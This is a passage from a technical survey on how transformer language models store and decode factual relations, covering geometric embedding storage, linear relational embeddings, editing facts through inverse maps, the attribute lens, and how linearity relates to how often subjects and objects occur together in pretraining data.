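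In their task, each of $R$ relations pairs $N$ subjects one-to-one with $N$ attributes, and all the relations draw on the same pool of attributes. A model therefore can't find the answer by intersecting a list of answers for *France* with a list for *capital*, because the list for *capital* would include the whole pool.

Their solution divides each subject's vector into one block per relation and writes the code for the right answer into each block. In an example with two countries and two relations, each code has two numbers: Paris is (1, 1), Tokyo is (1, −1), the euro is (−1, 1) and the yen is (−1, −1).

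| Token | Capital block | Currency block | Relation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *France* | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| *Japan* | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| *capital* | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| *currency* | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |

For the capital of France, attention adds the vectors for *France* and *capital*, which gives (1, 1), (−1, 1) and the relation number 1. The feed-forward network then has to keep the first block and delete the second. It gives block $\ell$ a penalty of $p = 2\,|j - \ell|$, where $j$ is the relation number, and replaces every number $v$ in the block with

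$$[v - p]_+ - [-v - p]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ means $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. In the capital block the penalty is zero, and the formula returns $v$ unchanged. In the currency block the penalty is 2. Since $v$ is either 1 or −1, both brackets are then zero, and the block disappears. What remains is (1, 1), the code for Paris. If the prompt contains *currency* instead, the relation number is 2, the capital block disappears and the output is (−1, 1), the euro.

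The feed-forward network in this example contains no information about France. To add Brazil, you give the country a vector with codes for Brasília and the real, and the network doesn't change. In the associative-memory account, adding Brazil means storing two more pairs in the weights.

### Why a short vector is enough

Theorem 4.1 of Ravfogel and colleagues states that a one-layer transformer can answer every question of this kind with an embedding dimension of

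$$d = 4R\log_2 N + 1$$

or, leaving out the constants, of order $R \log N$. The feed-forward network does not have to grow in proportion to the number of subjects.

The proof follows the example above. There is one block per relation and one extra number for the relation itself, and each block must be long enough to distinguish $N$ possible answers. Each number added to a code of 1s and −1s doubles the number of possible codes. Doubling the number of answers therefore lengthens each block by a constant amount, so block length grows logarithmically with $N$.

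The codes also have to differ enough that the right answer scores well above every wrong one. Ravfogel and colleagues choose them at random with length $6\log_2 N$ (the theorem has 4 instead of 6, but the length still grows as $\log N$). A standard probability bound shows that, with positive probability, no two codes have a dot product above $4.5\log_2 N$, so such a set of codes exists. For 4,096 answers, each block has 72 numbers, the right answer scores 72, and every wrong one scores at most 54.

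In the theorem, the model looks up one row of the embedding table per prompt instead of multiplying by a large matrix that contains every fact. This reduces the work per prompt but not the total storage. Each subject needs its own row of about $R \log N$ numbers, and random facts cannot be compressed, so the table grows with the number of facts, much as the weights do in the associative-memory account.

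### What training finds

The theorem shows only that a geometric solution exists. To test whether ordinary training finds it, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 random relations. As a control, they repeated the training with the entities' input embeddings frozen at their random initial values, so the other weights had to store the facts.

The models memorised all 16 relations (65,536 facts) at a dimension of 128 with learned embeddings, but needed 512 with frozen ones. The width of the feed-forward network grew with the dimension, so the frozen version had 16 times as many feed-forward weights. The learned version also used far fewer dimensions than the theorem's construction, which would need 769, because learned vectors can use any real numbers and need not keep the relations in separate blocks.

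Ravfogel and colleagues then fixed the number of relations at eight, varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768 and looked for the smallest dimension that gave 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, this dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theorem predicts. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the feed-forward width was fixed at 64, and with the square root of that number when the width was four times the dimension. Both results with frozen embeddings would follow if the number of feed-forward weights had to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

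Capacity alone does not show what the vectors contain, so they ran three further tests. To test the linear readout, they fitted one linear map per relation from a subject's embedding to the vector of its attribute, then tested each map on subjects not used to fit it. The maps were nearly perfect with learned embeddings and enough dimensions, but no better than chance with frozen embeddings. This is cleaner evidence than a probe of a pretrained model can give, because the facts are random and a map cannot predict an unfamiliar subject's capital from its language or spelling.

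To test whether the model uses this information, Ravfogel and colleagues swapped attributes. For one relation, they calculated the smallest change to the subject's vector that should replace the old attribute with a new one, as if changing France's capital to Tokyo. They scored whether the model's answer changed to match and whether its answers for the other relations stayed the same. The combined score was high in every setting with enough dimensions, but they picked the best of several versions of the intervention for each setting, which inflates the score somewhat.

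In the most informative test, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced all the facts with new random ones and used the linear maps to calculate subject vectors that encode the new attributes. Without retraining, the network answered questions about the new facts with what they describe as "substantial accuracy". It should have failed if the feed-forward network stored the old facts. The same procedure gave near-chance accuracy in the models with frozen embeddings.

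Garcia and colleagues replaced a transformer's feed-forward network with one that stored different facts. The model's answers changed to match, with very little effect on the facts the researchers meant to keep. Earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when they changed a tenth of the facts. So a feed-forward network can store facts, or select among them if they are already in the entity vectors.

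We cannot tell from a trained network's equations which of these it is. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a feed-forward network can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory of examples it has processed, and this should apply to a selector too. The two accounts differ in whether the weights have to change when the facts change.

It is less clear why training tends to produce the geometric solution. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise which nodes of a graph are connected. They use "geometric" slightly differently, to describe vectors whose closeness reflects distance in the whole graph, including between nodes that never occur together in training.

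Noroozizadeh and colleagues rule out several natural explanations for the geometry. The models had enough capacity for a lookup table, and the same small architectures did learn one when the embeddings were frozen. A lookup table was also easier to learn, taking two training steps in a tiny example while the geometry took about 100. The geometry also appeared without any training on longer paths. They trace it to a known tendency of simpler models to favour the broadest patterns in a graph, but leave its cause in transformers an open question.

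### Errors when the vector is too short

If the vectors have too few dimensions for all the facts, the relations have to share space. Selecting one attribute then also picks up parts of the others, so a model might answer *euro* when asked for the capital of France. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by training models with too few dimensions on 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, then categorizing every error. The last three columns give shares of the errors, not of all answers.

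| Embeddings | Dimension | Accuracy | Another attribute of the same subject | Same relation, nearby subject | Attribute close to the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Random wrong answer | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

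With learned embeddings, the three predicted types made up between 84% and 89% of errors at these dimensions, and nearly all of them had the right subject and the wrong relation. At dimension 48, the model gave 36% of its probability to the correct attribute and 34% to the same subject's other attributes. When it was wrong, the correct attribute typically ranked third out of 4,096. The models with frozen embeddings made this mistake less often at similar accuracy, but their rate of 39% was still about a hundred times chance, so the mistake alone does not prove geometric storage.

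Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that these errors resemble the false answers of large language models, which might confuse one capital city with another. But I expect that large models asked for a capital rarely answer *euro*, and confusing two capitals belongs in the table's "same relation, nearby subject" column, which accounts for only about 3% of errors.

Nichani and colleagues describe a mistake that is a closer match. Partway through training, their models had learned what each relation means but did not yet use the subject, so when asked for the capital of France, a model would give the capital of a random country. This can happen only if each relation has its own set of answers, such as capitals or presidents. In the task with a shared pool of answers, the relation alone does not narrow down the answer.

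### Chains of facts

Some questions combine several facts, such as "What is the currency of the country that Kyoto is in?" With $R$ relations, there are $R^k$ possible $k$-step questions about each subject, or 65,536 for 16 relations and four steps. Ravfogel and colleagues give two ways for a model to answer such questions directly. It can store the answers to all of a subject's questions in the subject's vector, which must then have a dimension of order $R^k \log N$. Or it can keep the vectors short and use a feed-forward network with a width of order $NR$, which is again a lookup table. They also prove that a model cannot keep both its vectors and its weights small, although their bound is loose for vectors of intermediate size.

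A model can avoid the trade-off by writing out the intermediate answers, which is known as chain of thought. Once it has written *Japan*, it can look up Japan's vector and read the currency from there. One layer with a dimension of order $R \log N + k$ is then enough for any number of steps.

In experiments with 2,048 subjects and a dimension of 256, models with learned embeddings and chain of thought were nearly perfect even at four steps and 16 relations. Without chain of thought, accuracy fell sharply as the steps and relations increased. With frozen embeddings, models failed in nearly every setting, with or without chain of thought.

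The exponential growth in difficulty applies to random facts, and structured facts can be much easier to learn. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a graph with many separate paths leading out from one central node. They trained models on all the individual connections and on the first step of 75% of the paths. Given the far end of a path outside that 75%, the models could name its first step with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Nodes on the same path had similar vectors, so the model could compare vectors instead of retracing the path. Landmarks, cities, countries and continents also form a branching structure, so chains of real geographical facts may be easier to learn than the results for random facts suggest.

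### What random one-to-one facts leave out

Real facts are correlated. If the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it is also in France, so a model does not need to store the two facts separately. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) provides a more extreme example, in which small models learn geometric relations among 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), which uses the same world, a typical training statement gives the distance between two cities identified only by arbitrary numbers. There are about 13.4 million pairs of cities, but two coordinates per city determine every distance, so a model that learns the coordinates does not need to store each distance separately. Random facts have no such structure, so experiments with them cannot show when a model would use it instead of storing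 each fact.

Shared structure may also make facts harder to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found that small transformers trained on a structured set of facts encoded its overall shape, and that editing facts could distort or destroy that shape. It also found similar effects for the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

Most real relations are not one-to-one either. For example, thousands of landmarks are in France. The geometric account should handle this easily, because the landmarks' vectors can all contain the same code for France, which would also make those vectors similar to one another. The simple matrix memory handles it less well, because its capacity can fall from about $d^2$ pairs to as few as $d$ when inputs share outputs. Neither theory covers questions with several correct answers, such as which cities are in France.

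The models in these experiments also have one token per entity, whereas a name like "Eiffel Tower" has several tokens and no embedding of its own. To study names with several tokens, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, almost all of which it memorised. Linear maps applied to all the tokens of a name recovered the right attribute for 71% of held-out cases from the embeddings and 52% after the layer. In a similar experiment with a single token for each entity, the figure was above 97%. Accuracy probably drops after the layer because at the name the model has to predict the next word of the sentence, which is usually not the attribute.

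The wording of the training text also affects how associations are stored. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes models trained on invented biographies. When the training data included each biography in several wordings, a nearly linear probe could read the person's attributes from the model's activations at the name. With only one wording, the information was spread across the words of the biography, and later training could barely teach the model to answer questions about it. A model can therefore memorise a text about a landmark without linking the facts in it to the landmark's name.

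Finally, a deep model does not face the choice that a single layer forces, because its early layers could enrich an entity's representation with attributes from their weights, and later layers could then select the attribute that the prompt asks for. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the geometric structure may emerge in the middle layers of real models, particularly for multi-token names, and their probes of pretrained models generally recovered attributes better from those layers than from the embeddings. If a probe finds France in a middle-layer activation at *Tower*, the fact may therefore have come from the embeddings, from the weights of earlier layers, or from both.

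## Affine maps from a subject to its associated object

If the activation at the end of a name already contains an entity's attributes, extracting one of them might take very little computation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that this holds for some relations. When one matrix and one constant vector replace most of GPT-J's layers, the answer usually stays the same for a country's capital but almost never for a company's CEO.

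### Deriving the map

In the prompt "The capital of France is", the subject is "France". Let $s$ be the activation at the subject's last token after some early or middle layer, and let $o$ be the vector after the last layer at the end of the prompt, which determines the next token. If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the model computes $o$ from $s$ by some function, $o = F(s)$. This function includes many layers of attention and feed-forward networks, and it need not be simple.

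Close to any one point, though, a smooth function is nearly linear. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$, and each of its entries gives the rate at which one number in $o$ changes as one number in $s$ changes. Near an example subject $s_i$, such as Italy,

$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i) = J_i\,s + \big(F(s_i) - J_i\,s_i\big)$$

The right-hand side is an affine function of $s$. It should work for subjects very close to Italy, but it could easily fail for Japan. Hernandez and colleagues therefore average the expansions around eight example subjects:

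$$W = \operatorname{mean}_i J_i, \qquad b = \operatorname{mean}_i\big(F(s_i) - J_i\,s_i\big), \qquad \mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

The affine map from a subject to its associated object is called a linear relational embedding, or LRE. The name comes from a 2001 proposal by Paccanaro and Hinton to represent entities as vectors and relations as matrices. The number $\beta$ corrects the map by making it steeper.

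For each of the eight examples, the prompt begins with the other seven and their answers, to indicate what kind of answer is expected. The method needs no other labels. It computes $W$ and $b$ from the model's own derivatives, which largely avoids the concern that a trained probe has learned the task itself. Hernandez and colleagues did some tuning, choosing one layer per relation and one value of $\beta$ per model.

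### Why the slope needs scaling up

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rearrange the map in a way that shows what $\beta$ does. They recalculate the constant for each value of $\beta$, which gives

$$\operatorname{mean}_i F(s_i) + \beta\,\operatorname{mean}_i J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The first term, the anchor, is the average output for the example subjects. Only the second term depends on which country is the subject. If the anchor is large and the second term is small, the map gives every country the same capital.

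Suppose the anchor gives *London* a score of 5, *Paris* 4, *Tokyo* 3 and *French* 0. These scores and the contributions of France in the third column are invented.

| Token | Anchor | France's contribution | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 2 | Total, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *London* | 5 | −0.3 | **4.7** | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| *Paris* | 4 | +0.5 | 4.5 | **5.0** | 6.5 |
| *Tokyo* | 3 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
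| *French* | 0 | +1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | **7.0** |

France's contribution favours *Paris* over the other two cities, but with $\beta = 1$ *London* still wins because it starts with a higher score. If Japan contributes −0.3 to *London*, −0.4 to *Paris* and +0.9 to *Tokyo*, *London* wins there too, by 4.7 to 3.9. With $\beta = 2$, the answers are *Paris* for France and *Tokyo* for Japan. With $\beta = 5$, the anchor, which made city names likely, has so little effect that the top token for France becomes *French*.

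For GPT-J, agreement between the map and the model similarly rises and then falls as $\beta$ increases. With $\beta = 0$, the map's output is the same for every subject, and it matched the model's 17% of the time on average across relations. Average agreement was 43% with $\beta = 1$, 59% with $\beta = 2.25$, the value Hernandez and colleagues chose, and 52% with $\beta = 5$. They keep $b$ fixed as $\beta$ changes, so increasing $\beta$ also magnifies whatever the subjects' activations have in common.

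They suspect that layer normalisation makes the slope too shallow, because it rescales vectors and so hides changes in their size. To measure the shortfall, they added up the model's true slope along the straight line between pairs of subjects. The true change was about 2.5 times what $W$ predicts for athletes' sports and about 4.2 times for capitals. A single $\beta$ for all relations is therefore a compromise, and Rohweder and colleagues choose one for each relation.

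### Faithfulness across 47 relations

An LRE is faithful to the extent that it gives the same top answer as the model for subjects that played no part in building it:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \text{share of subjects } s \text{ with } \arg\max_t\,[W_U\,\mathrm{LRE}(s)]_t = \arg\max_t\,[W_U\,F(s)]_t$$

Here $t$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The test uses only the first token of the answer, and Hernandez and colleagues included only facts that GPT-J gets right.

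They assembled more than 10,000 facts covering 47 relations. Of these relations, 26 are factual, and the others cover common sense, word forms and social biases. Faithfulness varied widely, but was above 60% for almost half of the relations. The table lists some of the relations between entities, and its last column is for the causal test described below.

| Relation | Possible objects | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
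|---|---|---|---|
| Country → largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country → capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Country → currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Landmark → continent | 5 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| City → country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Landmark → country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Product → company | 30 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person → mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Person → father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
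| Company → CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Rohweder and colleagues found almost the same extremes in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B: 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers.

For landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower, the map to a country agrees with GPT-J only about a third of the time, though this can also depend on which tokens of the name one reads. The map from a country to its capital does much better, but the evidence for it is limited because the data contain only 24 countries. Eight of them went into building the map, so each trial tested at most 16. Hernandez and colleagues averaged over 24 trials with different examples, which makes the result depend less on the choice of examples but adds no new countries.

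The number of possible answers also affects accuracy. With five continents to choose from, even a poor map will often be right. Antarctica is the answer for 74% of the continent relation, so a map that always gave that answer would probably have beaten the LRE's 56%. Long lists of people make the task harder, but the first-token rule can make it easier again, because the 968 fathers have only 400 different first tokens. University names often share a first token too. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people.

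GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6% of its answers. Changing the layer or the examples did not help. They conclude that the model uses a more complicated, nonlinear procedure for this relation. They also note that linear methods tend to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

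The other methods in that comparison help to show which parts of the LRE do the work:

- The logit lens decodes $s$ directly, with no map at all.
- A translation adds one constant vector to $s$, as in the word-vector analogy between capitals and countries.
- A linear regression predicts $o$ from $s$ after training on the same number of examples, eight.
- A final variant applies the LRE to the subject's embedding, before the early layers have enriched it.

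All four did worse than the LRE on every category of relation. The failure of the translation means that a constant offset between country and capital, which works tolerably for static word vectors, poorly describes what GPT-J does between these two points. The failure on embeddings suggests that the map depends on enrichment. Enrichment may matter less where a name's spelling reveals the answer, since the embedding itself was the best place to read the typical gender of a first name.

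The scores also depend on the layer. For an athlete's sport, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers drop information about the athlete to predict the next word of the prompt, which after "Lionel Messi" would be "plays". When they shortened the prompts to a bare list ("LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi"), so that the sport was the next word, faithfulness no longer fell. They chose each layer in the table above to suit the causal test, so another layer might give higher faithfulness.

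Rewording the prompt made little difference. Four ways of asking for a capital gave results between 84% and 87%. Maps built from prompts with examples worked about as well on activations from a prompt containing only the subject's name. This is evidence that the attribute was already in the activation, since the name alone gives no hint of the relation.

### Editing a subject through the inverse map

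A faithful map might still capture something that only correlates with what the model uses. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted the map. If $W$ describes how changes in the subject's representation change the output, then its inverse should give the change to France's representation that makes the model name Tokyo.

Let $o$ be the model's output vector for France and $o'$ its output vector for Japan. The edit is

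$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}\,(o' - o)$$

They add $\Delta s$ to the activation at the last token of *France* and let the model continue. The edit succeeds if *Tokyo* becomes the top prediction. Strictly, the formula for $\Delta s$ should also divide by $\beta$, but they omitted this step because larger edits worked better.

$W^{\dagger}$ is a low-rank inverse of $W$. An ordinary inverse amplifies errors in the directions that $W$ shrinks. Suppose $W$ doubles one direction and shrinks another by a factor of 100. The ordinary inverse halves the first and multiplies the second by 100, so an error of 0.1 in the second direction becomes 10, while a real difference of 1 in the first becomes 0.5. The low-rank inverse avoids this by keeping only the directions that $W$ stretches most. Hernandez and colleagues kept 68 of GPT-J's 4,096 directions for capitals and 97 for landmarks and countries.

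On average across relations, 81% of the edits succeeded. The rate was 99% for capitals and 68% for a landmark's country. Relations with more faithful maps tended to have higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.84. For selected relations, the edit worked about as well as replacing France's activation with Japan's, the expected upper limit.

Edits succeeded more often than the maps were faithful for nearly every relation, and even for CEOs they succeeded 31% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues take this to mean that an imperfect linear approximation can be good enough to steer the model. The edit test is also easier. A faithful map has to pick out the answer from all the tokens in the vocabulary, whereas an edit starts from a target vector that the model has already computed for another subject and only has to push in roughly the right direction.

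The causal test is also limited because it does not check what else an edit changes. An edit meant to change France's capital to Tokyo might also change its currency to the yen, because Japan's activation contains both. After an edit that made Google the creator of Siri, the model generated fluent text that mentioned Google Maps. This could result from a change to that one fact or from a wholesale shift towards Google.

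### Recovering facts the model does not output

Hernandez and colleagues also used LREs to look for facts that the model encodes but does not output. Their method, the attribute lens, is a logit lens that first applies the LRE for one relation, so it shows, for example, the most likely capital instead of the most likely next word.

The attribute lens was tested on two kinds of prompts designed to mislead GPT-J. One kind stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. The other stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. GPT-J would have answered each question correctly without the falsehood, but across 11,891 prompts of each kind it gave the right answer only 2% or 3% of the time. The attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the right answer first for 54% of the repetition prompts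 and 63% of the instruction prompts, and in the top three for 71% and 78%. The falsehoods had changed the model's output much more than they had changed the activation at the subject.

### Directions for "located in France"

An inverted map can also produce a direction for a particular attribute, such as being located in France. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, build an LRE for the relation, apply its low-rank inverse to the object vectors for France, average the results and scale the average to length one:

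$$v_{\text{France}} \propto \operatorname{mean}\big[W^{\dagger}(o - b)\big]$$

If a city is in France, its activation should have a larger dot product with $v_{\text{France}}$ than with $v_{\text{Germany}}$. To change the represented country from France to Germany, the researcher subtracts $v_{\text{France}}$ from the city's activation and adds $v_{\text{Germany}}$.

Because the LRE is now only an intermediate step, its output no longer has to decode to the right token. Chanin and colleagues could therefore take the object vector from a layer before the last and average over all of the object's tokens, which distinguishes names that start with the same word, such as "Bill Gates" and "Bill Clinton". They also discarded examples that the model gets wrong.

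They compared the directions with those of a support vector machine, a standard way of training a linear classifier, and with the average activation for each object.

| Method | Accuracy, Llama-2-7b | Successful edits, Llama-2-7b | Accuracy, GPT-J | Successful edits, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted LRE | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inverted LRE, original object vector | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
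| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average activation | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The advantage in edits is better supported than the advantage in accuracy. In GPT-J, the difference in accuracy from the support vector machine was not statistically significant, and the support vector machine did better on some splits of the data. These scores are not comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues, because the classifier chooses among the relation's known objects instead of the whole vocabulary, the new object only has to become more probable than the old one for an edit to count as successful, and the edit applies at every layer. The test also leaves out one-to-one relations such as capitals, because each direction needs at least one subject to build it and another to test it.

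When Chanin and colleagues built the LRE from a single example, it surprisingly gave more accurate directions if the example's object differed from the target object. Average accuracy was 69% with a different object and 31% with the same object, such as a French city used to find the direction for France. The researchers do not know why, but suspect that a different object keeps the map from overfitting its one example.

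They also point out that a right answer need not mean that the model has stored the fact. GPT-J outputs Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood, and it may do the same for some real people. If so, the model has no direction that represents the father, and the relation can look nonlinear because the model is predicting the answer from the surname.

### Whether linearity is an accident of coordinates

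Two models can assign the same probability to every next token and still use different internal vectors. The score of token $y$ after text $x$ is $f(x)^\top g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the final-layer vector and $g(y)$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Doubling one coordinate in every $f(x)$ and halving it in every $g(y)$ leaves all the scores unchanged. So a relation might be linear in one model and nonlinear in another that assigns the same probabilities.

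Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, prove that under certain conditions this cannot happen. The simplest case assumes that both models have the same number of dimensions and that one of them uses all of its dimensions. An earlier theorem then says that their vectors differ only by an invertible matrix, $f(x) = M\tilde{f}(x)$. Suppose the first model represents a query $q$ linearly, meaning that adding $q$ to any text $s$ has an affine effect, $f(s\,q) = A f(s) + a$. Substituting $M\tilde f$ for $f$ and multiplying by $M^{-1}$ gives

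$$\tilde{f}(s\,q) = (M^{-1}AM)\,\tilde{f}(s) + M^{-1}a$$

The second model also has an affine map, with a different matrix.

Marconato and colleagues extend this to models of different sizes and to models that leave some directions unused. An unused direction affects no token's score, so its contents could be distorted in any way, including nonlinearly, without changing the model's behaviour. The theorem therefore requires the linear relation to lie within the directions that do affect scores. Under that condition, either all models with the same output probabilities have the relation or none do.

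This result counts against the idea that linear relations are a quirk of one network's coordinates, but it applies only indirectly to the LREs above because it concerns final-layer vectors, while an LRE starts from an earlier layer. It also holds only if the two models share a vocabulary and agree exactly on every possible text, and separately trained models never agree that closely. It doesn't predict which relations should be linear, so the relation between a country and its capital, or a company and its CEO, could be linear or not.

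### Fitting the map to data

Jacobians are slow to compute and describe the model only near the example subjects. Several later methods instead fit the map to many subject–object pairs, as with an ordinary probe.

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) fits the map with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It scores each relation by how much closer in direction the map brings a subject's vector to the correct object's vector. Across 28 relations and four models, this score had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 with LRE faithfulness. The difference between capitals and fathers is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of using derivatives.

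Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, fit a map to the model's full set of answer probabilities. They choose a short list of possible answers, such as *past*, *present* and *future*, and record the probability the model gives each one when it sees both the text and the question. A linear probe then has to reproduce those probabilities from the activation for the text alone:

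$$p(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w_y^\top f(s) + b_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'}^\top f(s) + b_{y'})}$$

They fit $w_y$ and $b_y$ by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This is stricter than matching only the top token, because a map can rank the right token first and still give it far too much probability. Fitting probes is also much faster than fitting an LRE. Probes for every layer took about 40 minutes per relation, while an LRE took about 30 minutes for a single layer.

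Their four datasets test properties of whole sentences (language, tense, truth and whether the sentence expresses an opinion) rather than relations between named entities. For tense and truth, the probe's answers agreed closely with those of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with F1 scores (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of about 0.9 or higher. For language, the score was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. The LRE came close to the new probe only on truth.

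That comparison is somewhat unfair to the LRE, which needed a different prompt. With that prompt, Gemma tended to answer "Arabic" or "Swahili" regardless of the language, so the LRE was approximating a model that was performing badly. The KL-fitted probe was also trained on thousands of sentences, while an LRE uses only a few. The probe may well find linear structure that the LRE misses for entities too, but these experiments do not test that.

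### Maps to the vocabulary vectors of the answer

Ravfogel and colleagues tested their geometric account on pretrained models by fitting maps for entities. They used five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 42 relations involving people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained an affine map from the subject's activation to the unembedding matrix row for the first token of the correct answer. For the Eiffel Tower and its location, the target would be the row for *Paris*. They tested each map on the 20% of subjects held out from training.

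They scored the maps by mean reciprocal rank. The score is 1 if the right token ranks first in the whole vocabulary, 1/2 if it ranks second, and 1/10 if it ranks tenth. The table averages these scores over the five models.

| Category | Entities | Score from the embeddings | Score from the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 1,312 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
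| Programming languages | 328 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Films | 442 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The improvement over the layers fits the enrichment account. However, the scores from the embeddings are high for vectors that have not passed through any layer, perhaps partly because names give clues. A person's name often suggests their gender and main language, two of the seven relations for people. Country of birth was also among the easier relations for people in Qwen3-14B, while religion and occupation were harder.

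Ravfogel and colleagues had used Anthropic's Claude to compile these facts, with instructions to skip any entity it was unsure about. To rule out a problem with that data, they repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with the Wikidata database. They kept only facts whose correct first token was among the model's three most likely. In three models, the best layer ranked the correct token first in 53% to 55% of test cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The figure was about 85% for languages a person speaks and about 60% for the country relation. Scores peaked roughly three-quarters of the way through each model.

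The T-REx maps use the average over the name's tokens. For the main experiment, the paper describes the readout as the last token in one place and the average in another, but it reports that the two gave similar results.

According to Ravfogel and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues reported that subjects do not linearly encode these output vectors. This overstates the conflict, because Hernandez and colleagues never trained a map to the rows of the unembedding matrix. Their closest experiment replaced the subject's activation with the row for a new object, as a baseline for their edits. That tests whether the model can use the row as if it were a subject, and the baseline's poor performance is little evidence about whether a suitable map could produce the row from a subject.

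The studies also differ in what they ask of a map and how they find it. An LRE aims at the model's final-layer vector $o$ and relies on derivatives at eight subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues aim at the answer token's own row and train on hundreds of subjects for most categories. Their objective rewards a map for pointing in the right direction and ignores the length of its output:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos\big(W_r\,s + b_r,\; u_{t}\big)$$

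where $u_t$ is the row for the correct token. When they used squared error instead, which penalises errors of length too, the outputs shrank towards zero.

The maps in the two studies have nearly the same form, since both studies end by comparing the map's output with the rows of the unembedding matrix, although Ravfogel and colleagues call their target the more demanding one. Much of the difference in results may come from the amount of training data. The regression that Hernandez and colleagues tried did worse than the LRE with only eight examples, and hundreds of examples unsurprisingly help.

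An LRE is meant to match the model's own answer, whereas these maps are trained on more data to predict the correct one. As with other trained probes, they could do so partly from information that the model does not use. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational, unlike their evidence from swapping attributes in small models. Their company relations include the main founder but not the CEO, so it is also unknown whether a trained map would succeed on the CEO relation, where every method failed on GPT-J.

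### Linearity and how often names occur together

Part of the variation between relations seems to come from the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens of training text and counted how often each subject appeared in the same sequence as its object. They then built LREs at eight points during training.

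They judged an LRE mainly by how often its edits succeeded, because early in training a model often gives the same answer to every input, and a map can then be faithful just by giving that answer too. In the OLMo models, this success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often, on average, a relation's subjects and objects occurred together. The correlation was weaker with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59).

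Merullo and colleagues also found rough thresholds, above which the average success rate of edits exceeded 90%:

| Model | Average co-occurrences of subject and object |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

A relation that passed the co-occurrence threshold early in training usually had a good linear map by then. The larger OLMo model needed fewer co-occurrences than the smaller one, but Merullo and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about size because they studied only three models. Some relations had good maps even below the threshold.

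Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to estimate how often a name occurs in a model's training data from the quality of the model's LREs. It did much better than a regression based on the model's accuracy and answer probabilities, and it still worked when applied to a model with different training data.

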